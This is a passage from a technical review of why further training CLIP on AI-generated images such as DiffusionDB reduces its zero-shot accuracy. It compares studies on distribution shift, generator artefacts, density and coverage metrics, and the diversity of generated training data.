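Rodas and colleagues tested whether continued pretraining harms the image vectors of models trained without captions. Their method, DIET-CP, gives each training picture its own label and trains the model to recognise altered copies of it. They ran it for 150 epochs on at most 1,000 pictures from each dataset, updating only the last two blocks of the network. They then measured the results with a linear probe, scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the average score over nine sets of medical images rose from 74.8 to 79.2, and the score on galaxy images from 57.4 to 63.0. The score fell from 61.0 to 48.6 on aircraft photographs and from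 77.6 to 69.0 on food photographs.

The probe tested DINOv3 on the same kind of picture it had just trained on, so forgetting one subject while learning another doesn't explain the drop on aircraft. DINOv3 already had good features for ordinary photographs, and training on 1,000 more pictures with a cruder objective made them worse. CLIP is also strong on photographs, so it has a lot of accuracy to lose on ImageNet. But the learning rate was 10⁻⁴ and the batches held only 32 pictures, so the settings may explain part of the loss here too.

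### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate regions, and researchers call this separation the modality gap. Because of it, the similarity between an image and a text in the original model is mostly between 0 and 0.3, even when they match. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tracked this gap while fine-tuning CLIP on successive groups of classes from ImageNet-R, a set of renditions such as drawings and paintings. The average similarity between images and class names fell steadily, so the gap widened, and accuracy fell too.

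Huang and colleagues added a loss that pulls matching vectors together, which narrowed the gap but didn't stop the model from forgetting. A high temperature also narrows the gap, according to earlier work that Roth and colleagues cite to explain their own losses. Accuracy falls whether the gap widens or narrows, so its size is probably a sign of how far the model has drifted, not the cause of the drop in accuracy.

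Within one round of training, Huang and colleagues saw the similarity of images to their correct class names rise first, then level off as the similarity to the wrong names began to drop. As a remedy, they measure the average similarity to the wrong names during the first round and limit training to the number of epochs before that average has shifted by more than a set fraction. Balestriero and colleagues could have tracked the same average on ImageNet-100 after each epoch with little computation. A large shift in the first epoch would have suggested that the text and image vectors had moved relative to each other.

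### How large a fall needs no generated images

| Study | New training images | Loss | Tested on | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balestriero and colleagues, after one epoch | Generated images | Probably contrastive | ImageNet-100 | 18.7 |
| Xia | Satellite images | Class labels | CIFAR-100 | about 36 |
| Zheng and colleagues, all eleven datasets | Mostly photographs | Class names | Datasets not yet reached | 24.8 |
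| Zheng and colleagues, first dataset only | Aircraft photographs | Class names | Caltech101 | 21.3 |
| Ding and colleagues | Objects cut from photographs | Class names | 351 ImageNet classes | 18.5 |
| Roth and colleagues | 41 mixed datasets | Contrastive | 22 other datasets | 3.2 |

Further training on real images can therefore lower accuracy by well over 18.7 points. However, all the large falls on real images come from training on class labels or names. A few dozen names expose the text encoder to far less text than two million prompts do, and the loss function doesn't penalize changes to the embeddings of any other text. Roth and colleagues probably used the same kind of loss function as Balestriero and colleagues, and their model's accuracy fell about a sixth as much. Their run is an imperfect control because about 7% of its new images are generated.

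The tests also differ. Ding and colleagues' 351 classes give a model more chances to confuse one class with another than 100 do, so the same shift in the vectors would probably lower accuracy more there. An average over many datasets can change little even when accuracy on one of them falls sharply. Roth and colleagues also started from different weights and replayed old data throughout, whereas Balestriero and colleagues mention no replay.

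Even two results on ImageNet-100 may not be comparable. Without further training, Zheng and colleagues' ViT-B/16 gets 74.9% and Balestriero and colleagues' ViT-B/32 gets 77.7%, although ViT-B/16 is usually more accurate. The two groups probably used different sets of 100 classes or different text templates.

With those reservations, careful contrastive training on real image-caption pairs should lower CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by 0 to about 5 points, if the temperature is near 0.01 and the learning rate is scaled to the batch size. A starting temperature of 0.1 could lower it by around 20 points even without generated images, and a learning rate that is far too high might do similar damage. Balestriero and colleagues reported neither the temperature nor the learning rate.

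## Distribution shift between generated images and photographs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is tested on. The difference was large in the DiffusionDB experiment, where CLIP trained on generated images that Discord users had requested and was tested on photographs of named objects. Real images can also cause such a shift. Training on Xia's satellite pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 36 points. If DiffusionDB lowered accuracy mainly because it was unlike ImageNet, two million fantasy paintings by human artists might have lowered it about as much.

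### Four shifts in DiffusionDB

Training on generated images can combine at least four shifts: visual artefacts, wrong details, a different mix of subjects, and captions that do not describe the image.

Visual artefacts are traces of the generation process, such as smeared edges or malformed eyes, that can appear whatever the subject. DiffusionDB has some additional artefacts because users chose their own settings. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for a plague doctor in a Victorian city, allowed only two generation steps, and got a blur. Failures that bad are rare, but milder artefacts probably appear in much of the collection.

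Generated images can be recognisable but wrong in their details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that Stable Diffusion often drew A320s with other arrangements of engines or wheels. Such errors hardly matter for a class like "teapot", but they do for ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds, because a model trained on keeshonds with the wrong ears learns to associate those ears with the breed. Nobody knows how common these errors are in DiffusionDB, because Wang and colleagues checked its images only with CLIP similarity, which can miss even gross errors. Geng and colleagues show three generated "flutes" that look nothing like flutes but have CLIP scores of 0.285, 0.265 and 0.263, all above the 0.249 that was enough to put a real web image in the top 30% for that class.

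A different mix of subjects can lower zero-shot accuracy even if every generated image is flawless. DiffusionDB, for instance, has many pictures of politicians, but ImageNet has no class for any particular person. Differences in style and framing matter too, since a painted beagle in a dramatic pose differs from the beagles in people's snapshots. CLIP is most likely to forget classes that seldom appear in the new data.

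Captions that do not describe the image are the only shift that directly affects the text encoder. Severe mismatches between prompt and image are too rare in DiffusionDB to explain much of the accuracy loss, so the style words in its prompts are a more likely cause.

A collection of photographs can differ from ImageNet in its subjects and captions as much as DiffusionDB does. Artefacts and wrong details come mostly from the image generator. The artificial origin of the images therefore matters to the extent that these flaws lower accuracy when the subjects and captions already match the test.

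### Generated images compared with sketches

He, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Is Synthetic Data from Generative Models Ready for Image Recognition?*, matched the subjects of their generated images to a test by starting from its class names. A language model expanded each name into varied sentences, and the text-to-image model GLIDE turned the sentences into pictures. The researchers discarded pictures that CLIP did not confidently assign to the intended class. Then they froze CLIP's image encoder and trained only a classifier on top of it, with its weights initialized to the text vectors of the class names.

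Training on GLIDE's images raised CLIP's accuracy on all 17 datasets that He and colleagues tried, by an average of 4.31 percentage points for the model with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a convolutional network) and 2.90 for ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 model gained 17.86 points on EuroSAT's satellite images but only 0.45 on ImageNet. He and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how closely GLIDE's pictures resemble each test. For instance, GLIDE tends to centre one object in the frame, so its pictures poorly match tests made up of whole scenes.

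They then trained more of the ResNet-50 on the EuroSAT pictures:

| Share of weights trained (%) | Accuracy on real EuroSAT images (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (released model) | 37.51 |
| 0.02 (classifier only) | 55.37 |
| 0.04 | 55.11 |
| 62.50 | 55.23 |
| 64.06 | 54.56 |
| 69.53 | 54.34 |
| 82.81 | 53.63 |
| 92.19 | 52.09 |

The model whose encoder was trained most heavily was 3.3 points less accurate than the one with only a new classifier, but still 14.6 points more accurate than the released model. This result is far from an 18.7-point loss, presumably partly because every training image showed one of the test classes.

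The ResNet-50 has batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using running averages of the training images' statistics. When He and colleagues let those averages update on generated images, EuroSAT accuracy was 44.73%, against 55.37% with the averages frozen. The DiffusionDB run can't have had this problem, because CLIP's Vision Transformers have no such layers.

To find out why the encoder got worse, He and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with three training sets: ImageNet's own photographs, sketches of the same classes from ImageNet-Sketch, and images generated by GLIDE. Before this training, the released CLIP model had a zero-shot accuracy of 60.33%.

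| Training images | Classifier only (%) | Whole model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 70.09 | 76.17 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.50 | 60.34 |
| Generated images | 60.78 | 60.35 |

Training the whole model worked much better than training only the classifier when the images were photographs, but slightly worse when they were sketches or generated images. He et al. conclude that the domain gap, their term for distribution shift, is the main reason generated images harm the encoder.

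The conclusion is plausible, but the table only weakly supports it. The test has 50,000 photographs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and training the encoder lowered accuracy by 0.16 points with sketches and 0.43 with generated images. Both models ended with almost the same accuracy as the released model. The table shows that sketches and generated images were about equally useless for this purpose, but not that they do damage in the same way.

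Better support comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues deliberately narrowed the shift. They trained on generated images together with 16 real satellite images per class. Starting generation from real images with noise added, instead of from pure noise, reduced the distance between the generated and real sets, measured by FID, from 90.85 to 37.18. Accuracy rose from 87.10% to 88.47%. GLIDE still generated the images, so the fact that they were AI-generated can't by itself explain the earlier shortfall.

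For the DiffusionDB run, this suggests that the distribution shift may matter more than the images being generated. If so, generated images that suit the test and have sensible captions should do little harm, or some good. In *SynthCLIP* (2024), for example, the performance of OpenAI's released ViT-B/16 improved after further training on the paper's own set of captioned generated images.

### Generated images compared with photographs of the same things

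Comparing generated images with photographs of the same subjects is more useful than comparing them with sketches, which people would rarely choose as training data. Geng and colleagues could make this comparison because Stable Diffusion's training data, LAION-2B, is public. For each class in a test, they either generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or searched LAION-2B for real ones, by looking for the class name in the caption or for a similar CLIP vector. They kept the 30% of images in each class with the highest CLIP similarity to the class name. A generator trained on LAION-2B can't contain information about the world that LAION-2B lacks, so the comparison measures what generation adds or loses.

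Their starting point was a ViT-B/16 CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B, and they trained its image encoder on one set or the other with class labels. They also tried the contrastive loss, which did worse throughout. The five tests were ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flower species. Linear probe accuracy on aircraft shows the size of the difference:

| Further training on | Probe accuracy, aircraft (%) |
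|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated images | 68.7 |
| 250,000 generated images | 70.7 |
| 500,000 generated images | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved photographs | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved photographs | 82.7 |

Here one photograph was as useful as about 33 generated pictures, but the ratio depends on the task. It was about five when He and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights to recognise CIFAR-100's classes, with 50,000 generated pictures doing about as well as 9,500 real ones.

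Aircraft was the test on which generated images helped most. On textures, 110,000 of them raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, and adding more made it fall again. On ImageNet, car models and flowers, generated images could lower zero-shot accuracy below that of the untouched model, and larger sets of them lowered it further while barely changing the linear probe. Retrieved photographs matched or beat generated ones on all five tests and never did harm. (Geng and colleagues' zero-shot classifier starts from the text vectors and then trains along with the encoder, so it isn't quite the measure Balestriero and colleagues used.)

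The findings of Geng and colleagues withstand several obvious objections. They removed any copies of test images from the photographs in advance. They later removed everything resembling the tests' training images, about 1.9% of the photographs on average, and the results hardly changed. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3 gave the same ordering as 1.5, and so did other ways of writing the prompts. Training on the aircraft photographs plus generated images produced a significantly worse model than training on the photographs alone. The training settings don't explain the results either, since Geng and colleagues chose the learning rate and the best epoch for each test using held-out images.

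This comparison provides the control that the DiffusionDB experiment lacks, though with class labels instead of captions. It corrects the reading of He and colleagues' results in one respect, because generated images are not equivalent to photographs even when their subjects match. On ImageNet, generated images can do harm that photographs of the same classes do not.

In the aircraft results, the model trained on 15,000 photographs and the one trained on 500,000 generated pictures had about the same probe accuracy, but their zero-shot accuracies were 39.5% and 28.9%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures look enough like aircraft to improve the image vectors in general, but lack the details that tie a particular vector to the name "Airbus A320". If the same happened with DiffusionDB, Balestriero and colleagues' model would have kept more of its image features than its zero-shot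 accuracy implies.

### Artefacts, wrong details and the last layers

Geng and colleagues also tried to find out what was wrong with the generated images. They added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting images keep the content of the photographs but pick up the generator's artefacts. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise is added, and from about 0.6 upwards the process starts to destroy details such as an aircraft's engines.

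Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, but on ImageNet it made no significant difference until the strength reached 0.5. Even at 0.5, where the artefacts are heavy but the engines are still right, training on the treated photographs worked much better than training on pictures generated from scratch. So the artefacts do some of the harm, mainly on fine distinctions, and the content of the pictures accounts for much of the rest. Training on aircraft photographs with ruined engines also worked better than training on the generated pictures. Geng and colleagues think this is because the treated photographs keep the composition of the originals, which would mean that framing is part of the problem as well as wrong details.

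Hennicke, Adriano and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet-100 from random weights, without using CLIP. The network reached 87.8% accuracy when trained on real photographs and 64.8% when trained on the same number of images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, a gap of 23 points.

They divided the network into 18 layers, most of them blocks of several smaller ones, and built hybrids. In one series, they froze the first layers of the network trained on photographs and trained the remaining layers from scratch on generated images. Taking up to 14 layers from the photograph-trained network gained at most 2.0 points over the network trained only on generated images. Taking layers 15 to 17 as well gained another 18.4 points. In that hybrid, only the final classifier learned from generated images, and it did nearly as well as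 one trained on photographs. He and colleagues had also found with CLIP that generated images are good enough to train a classifier on top of a good encoder.

The reverse series gave consistent results. When the first 16 layers came from the network trained on generated pictures and the last two were trained on photographs, accuracy was only 3.5 points lower than in the network trained entirely on photographs. Taking the seventeenth layer from the generated-picture network as well lowered accuracy by a further 11.3 points.

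Early layers in such networks respond to edges and textures, and late ones to parts and whole objects. Early layers trained on generated pictures work well on photographs, which suggests that low-level artefacts are not the main problem. Correcting for differences in average brightness and contrast gained about one point, and removing local texture from both sets did not close the gap. For ImageNet, then, both groups' evidence suggests that the gap comes more from the objects and how they appear than from low-level artefacts. But late layers also depend on how varied the examples are, so the layer experiments can't distinguish wrong details from a lack of variety. A ResNet-50 that starts from random weights has no earlier abilities to forget, so the 23 points are not an estimate of what a trained CLIP would lose.

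### When the prompt means something else

A generator can also make a good image of the wrong thing. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 1,200 training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the class descriptions as prompts. ImageNet's "drake" is a duck, but Stable Diffusion generated images of the musician Drake. Sometimes the mismatch arises because the photographs are unusual. ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show a particular kind of labelled clay jar, while Stable Diffusion generated images of whiskey jugs in general.

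Marwood and colleagues reworded 105 class descriptions to remove ambiguity. This raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images from 23.0% to 26.3% on ImageNet photographs, still far below the 80.8% of a classifier trained on photographs. Ambiguity greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes but has little effect on most. Lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2.5 helped much more, raising accuracy to 43.4%, and adding random words about size, position and picture quality to the prompts raised it to 45.3%.

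They then used a CLIP model, without training it, to see where the pictures land among its vectors. The vector that stands for a class can come from the prompt text, as in ordinary zero-shot classification, or from averaging many images of the class. Six of their results fit together, all using the pictures with a guidance scale of 2.5:

| Class vectors from | Photographs classified correctly (%) | Generated images classified correctly (%) |
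|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Average of photographs | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Average of generated images | 61.2 | 82.0 |

Marwood and colleagues attribute the rise from 74.9% to 82.0% to a shift in meaning: the average picture for a class has drifted away from its prompt. But accuracy on photographs also rises by 5.0 points when class averages replace the prompts, so most of the 7.1-point gain is probably the ordinary advantage of an average over a single sentence. The third row is stronger evidence of a shift. Class vectors made from generated images classify photographs 13.9 points less accurately than class vectors made from photographs, and 8.9 points less accurately than the text alone. Although the generated images depict ImageNet's own classes, their positions in CLIP's vector space differ noticeably from those of photographs. Training that pulled the text vectors towards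 the generated images would, to that extent, pull the class names away from the photographs.

The classes "hammer" and "nail" show two ways this can go wrong. Using class vectors from the prompts, CLIP labeled only 14% of ImageNet's hammer photographs as hammers, and 16% of the generated hammer images, most of which did not show coherent objects. It labeled 58% of the nail photographs as nails, and 84% of the generated nail images, which actually show screws, nuts and bolts. Because these images match CLIP's vector for "nail" better than real nails do, a filter based on CLIP similarity would keep them, and further training on them would reinforce the mistake.

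Another test by Hennicke and colleagues shows most clearly how much depends on the generator's prompt. With text prompts, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave an ImageNet-100 accuracy of 40.3%, far below the 64.8% from version 1.4, so a newer generator is not necessarily a better source of training images. They then used a version of the generator that accepts CLIP image vectors, and gave it the vector of a real ImageNet photograph for each picture. Accuracy rose to 66.6%, a gain of 26.3 points, which is larger than the whole gap between photographs and version 1.4's pictures. A perfect caption could not achieve this much, because an image vector carries information about pose, setting and composition that no short caption contains. The gain still suggests that much of the shift lies in what the generator has to draw, and DiffusionDB's prompts described images very unlike ImageNet's.

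### What CLIP's image vectors contain about an image's origin

All of this assumes that CLIP's image encoder represents generated images and photographs differently. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) tested that in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, using four recent diffusion models, including Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They had a language model describe each photograph in a collection of professional and mobile-phone pictures, and the diffusion models generated counterparts from the descriptions. They then trained a linear classifier on the image vectors of a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 to tell the two sets apart. It reached a mean average precision of 0.92, where guessing would give about 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. ViT-B/32, the model size used in the DiffusionDB experiment, did about as well.

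CLIP loses some of that information when it converts the encoder's output into the shorter vector that it compares with text, but most survives. The detector's score fell from 0.921 to 0.893 on a related measure, where guessing also scores 0.5. The vectors used for zero-shot classification therefore still contain information about whether an image is a photograph or generated.

Willi and colleagues described the difference by comparing the vectors with 168 pairs of opposite phrases, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". The generated counterparts shifted towards clean framing and clean rendering in low light, and away from the look of instant film or documentary photography. Pictures that the detector rated as more likely to be generated showed the same shift. No single pair accounted for the result, and all 168 together scored 0.834, so the pairs don't capture all of the difference.

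There is also no general "generated" direction in CLIP's vectors. The detector trained on the diffusion images scored 0.42, worse than guessing, on an older collection made mostly by generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator. Even when both collections contained diffusion images, detectors trained on one scored only 0.61 and 0.79 on the other. Findings about today's polished generators may therefore not describe Stable Diffusion's output from August 2022 very well.

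A detectable difference between generated images and photographs doesn't mean that the model learned to use it during training on DiffusionDB. Every picture in those batches was generated, so a feature they all share can't help match a picture to its caption, and the contrastive loss does not reward it. The loss can reward the model for representing polish that varies from picture to picture, because many prompts ask for it by name. To test whether this kind of shift contributed to the 18.7-point drop, someone with the trained weights could use the phrase pairs to sort ImageNet's photographs from tidiest to messiest, then check whether the model lost more accuracy on the messy ones.

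## Loss of diversity and the narrowing toward a generated style

A set of generated images can lack variety even when every image is realistic. A thousand realistic images of beagles sitting mid-frame in soft light would leave out beagles that are running, half hidden or badly photographed. FID doesn't isolate this problem because it combines realism and variety in one score.

### Density and coverage

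Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two numbers instead. A neural network first converts *N* real images and *M* generated images into vectors. Each real vector *X<sub>i</sub>* then gets a ball *B<sub>i</sub>* around it, which reaches as far as the *k*-th nearest other real vector. With *Y<sub>j</sub>* for the generated vectors, and **1** for a function that equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise,

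$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(Y_j \in B_i) \qquad\quad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\text{some } Y_j \in B_i)$$

Density is the average number of balls that a generated image lands in, divided by *k*. It is high when generated images crowd into regions where real images are common, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

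Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, the real images lie at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and *k* = 1. One generator makes a narrow set of images at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Another makes a spread-out set at −0.5, 2.5, 7, 12 and 15.

| Real image | Its ball | Narrow set: images inside | Spread-out set: images inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
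| 6 | 3 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 to 14 | 0 | 2 |

The narrow set has a density of 10/5 = 2 and a coverage of 2/5, or 40%. The spread-out set has a density of 5/5 = 1 and a coverage of 80%, although its image at 15 is unlike any real one.

If the generator matched the real distribution perfectly, the expected density would be exactly 1. Naeem and colleagues proved that the expected coverage would be

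$$1 - \frac{(N-1)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

In the example, a perfect generator's expected coverage is 1 − 4/9, or 56%, so it would usually miss some of the five real images. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and *k* = 5, the settings Naeem and colleagues recommend, its expected coverage is 96.9%. Coverage figures from different sample sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

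A high coverage score doesn't guarantee variety, though a low one is a clear warning that variety is missing. The isolated real image at 10 has a ball four times as wide as the one at 0, so a generated image far from it can still count as covering it. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) limits the size of such balls for this reason. In a test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 while the spread of the generated data grew considerably.

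### Newer generators, worse training images

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* to compare thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class name alone as the prompt and a guidance scale of 2.0. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each set of 100,000 images and tested it on ImageNet photographs and on new images from the same generator.

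| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on new images from the same generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
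| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| FLUX-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| FLUX-schnell | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The oldest generator gave the most accurate classifier and the newest gave the least accurate, but accuracy did not fall steadily in between. SDXL-Turbo, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX-schnell, which are fast versions that generate an image in four steps, each gave a less accurate classifier than its slower counterpart. Without these three, average accuracy is 45.5% for generators from 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025, but the 2022 figure comes from only one generator and the 2025 figure from only two. Object detectors trained on images from five of the generators showed a similar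 decline.

Most of the classifiers did very well on new images from their own generator, so poor training can't explain these results. The one trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures but 9.9% of photographs. A classifier trained on photographs, however, recognised generated images fairly well. So the individual generated pictures mostly show the right thing, but together they leave out much of what distinguishes the classes in photographs.

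Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density and coverage with the image encoder of a CLIP ViT-L model. Classifiers did better on photographs when their training set had lower density and higher coverage. Many of the training sets that gave the worst results had high density and low coverage. Images from SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both, which suggests a distribution shift, since many of them lie far from any photograph.

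Adamkiewicz and colleagues tried longer prompts, using a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to describe each training photograph in two or three sentences. Coverage rose, density fell and accuracy improved, especially for the generators that had done worst with class names. Some of these, including Qwen-Image, lost more than the others when there were only 100 different descriptions per class for the same 500 images. A generator that follows its prompt closely seems to draw much the same picture each time it gets the word "goldfish", so the variety has to come from the prompts. The descriptions are a best case, since anyone who has the photographs to describe could train on them directly.

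DiffusionDB's images come from about 1.5 million different prompts and from version 1 of Stable Diffusion, the same family as the best generator in the comparison. The decline among newer generators therefore can't have caused the 18.7-point loss, but it would matter to anyone who repeated the run with a 2025 model and short prompts.

### Texture, structure and fine detail

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested structure and texture separately to find what was wrong within the generated images. For structure, they converted all the images to depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera and leave out colour and texture. For texture, they used BagNet, a classifier limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The gap between training on generated images and training on photographs was much smaller for structure than for texture. Detailed prompts improved the structure but barely changed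 the texture.

Filtering the images gave a similar result. The gap was larger on images with only fine detail (high frequencies) than on images with only the gradual changes of light and colour (low frequencies), and detailed prompts did little to close it. (The paper's description of the two filters swaps the bands, but its results fit the usual meaning of high-pass and low-pass.)

Some of the damage to fine detail comes from compression in the generator's autoencoder. To measure this alone, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through three autoencoders without generating anything. They trained classifiers on the results and tested them on unaltered photographs:

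| Training photographs | Whole image (%) | High frequencies only (%) | Low frequencies only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through FLUX's autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The autoencoders lowered accuracy by about 14 points when only fine detail was available, but by 2.4 to 3.3 points on whole images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the autoencoder accounts for 2.5 points of the total gap of 27.5. Accuracy was about the same with all three autoencoders, so they don't explain why newer generators make worse training images.

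Hennicke and colleagues found that removing local texture did not close their gap on ImageNet-100, which seems to conflict with these results. Both findings can be right, because the depth maps narrowed the gap without closing it. Hennicke and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and texture may be a smaller part of the problem with older generators, which Adamkiewicz and colleagues found produce better textures.

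### Diversity against recognisability

The thirteen generators differ in many ways besides the variety of their images. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied that variety more directly in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. They made 54 training sets for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each with 1.3 million images and its own combination of generator (Stable Diffusion, Imagen or Muse), guidance scale and type of prompt. They trained a ViT-B/16 classifier on each set and tested it on ImageNet photographs.

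They also measured two properties of each set, using 50 generated images per class and a classifier trained on ImageNet. Recognisability is the F1 score of that classifier on the generated images, averaged over classes. Diversity is the standard deviation of its features within a class, also averaged over classes. These are some of the results with Stable Diffusion:

| Prompt | Guidance scale | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on photographs (%) |
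|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 1.5 | 0.499 | 0.778 | 48.1 |
| Class name | 2 | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.8 |
| Class name | 7.5 | 0.780 | 0.541 | 31.2 |
| Class name | 10 | 0.787 | 0.524 | 26.1 |
| Class name and caption of a real photograph | 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.0 |
| Class name and caption of a real photograph | 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.4 |
| Sentence that a language model wrote around the class name | 2 | 0.315 | 0.850 | 38.4 |

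The first four rows are the best evidence for the diversity explanation. As the guidance scale rises, the images become easier to recognise but the classifier trained on them gets worse, probably because the images vary less. Adding more images doesn't make up for this. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, a classifier trained on images generated from class names at a guidance scale of 7.5 reached 25.2% accuracy with one million images and 26.9% with 64 million. At a scale of 2, the same increase raised accuracy from 39.1% to 46.0%. DiffusionDB's users also chose high scales, though their prompts varied far more than a list of class names.

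The last row suggests that more diversity doesn't always make a better training set. That set was the most varied of those made at a guidance scale of 2, and it gave the worst classifier, presumably because many of its pictures didn't clearly show the class. The best sets were reasonably varied and also showed the class reasonably clearly.

Fan and colleagues then asked why generated images help some classes more than others. In their experiments the test loss *L* fell with the number of training images *D* approximately as

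$$L \propto D^{-k}$$

up to about four million images. (This *k* has nothing to do with the *k* in coverage.) The larger *k* is, the more a class benefits from extra images. They estimated it separately for each of the 1,000 classes, using Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2 with captions. Classes with more recognisable images had a higher *k*, while diversity had almost no correlation with it. The classes that did worst, such as "tiger cat" and "vine snake", were mostly ones that the generator drew wrongly. Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong content is the main reason generated images fall behind photographs in training classifiers. The shortfall was smaller in the CLIP models that they trained from scratch.

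This weakens the diversity explanation less than it seems to. All 1,000 classes came from one of the best settings, which already avoided the worst loss of variety. Fan and colleagues also suspect that diversity is noisier when measured for one class than for a whole dataset. And when they sorted the classes into ten groups by *k*, average diversity rose and then fell, a pattern that a simple correlation would miss. A sensible reading is that lack of variety causes most of the harm at high guidance scales, and that wrong content matters more when the scale is low and the prompts are varied.

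Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2 for all thirteen generators they compared, but in these experiments the best scale was 2 for Stable Diffusion, 1.5 for Imagen and 0.3 for Muse. Some of the newer generators may have done badly partly because that setting didn't suit them.

### Restoring variety

If narrow images cause the harm, more varied images should reduce it. In *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added variety through the prompts. They had a language model write 600 scene descriptions for each ImageNet class, covering foreground, background, lighting and camera angle. For half of the images, they replaced "photograph" in the prompt with one of 60 art styles. They also resolved ambiguous class names like "crane" by listing the possible meanings and choosing the one whose CLIP text vector best matched the real photographs.

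Adding generated images to ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs made classifiers trained on them more accurate. A ResNet-50 rose from 76.74% to 79.27% on ImageNet. DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer, rose from 78.97% to 81.32%, and from 28.49% to 42.29% on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy kept improving until there were six times as many generated images as photographs. With an earlier method, which fine-tuned the generator on ImageNet first, a ResNet-50 did worse than with photographs alone once there were more than four times as many generated images as photographs.

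Yu and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning made the images less varied. They couldn't test this because the earlier method's images were not public, so they rely on a visual comparison of published samples. Their comparison of prompts is better evidence. With the same generator and training method, the varied prompts did better than "A photo of a {class name}", and their advantage grew as the number of generated images rose from 1.2 to 6 million.

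The large gain on sketches probably has a second cause, since images in 60 art styles resemble sketches more than ordinary photographs do. Prompts that add variety can also reduce the distribution shift, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Photographs made up half of every batch, and accuracy began to fall when Yu and colleagues raised the generated share to 70%. Balestriero and colleagues mention no photographs in their training data.

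In *LoFT*, Kim, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a few real photographs to guide Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each photograph, they trained a small set of extra weights until the generator could reproduce it closely. To make a new image, they averaged the extra weights from two photographs of the same class. They then fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 model on the generated images by training small sets of extra weights in both encoders.

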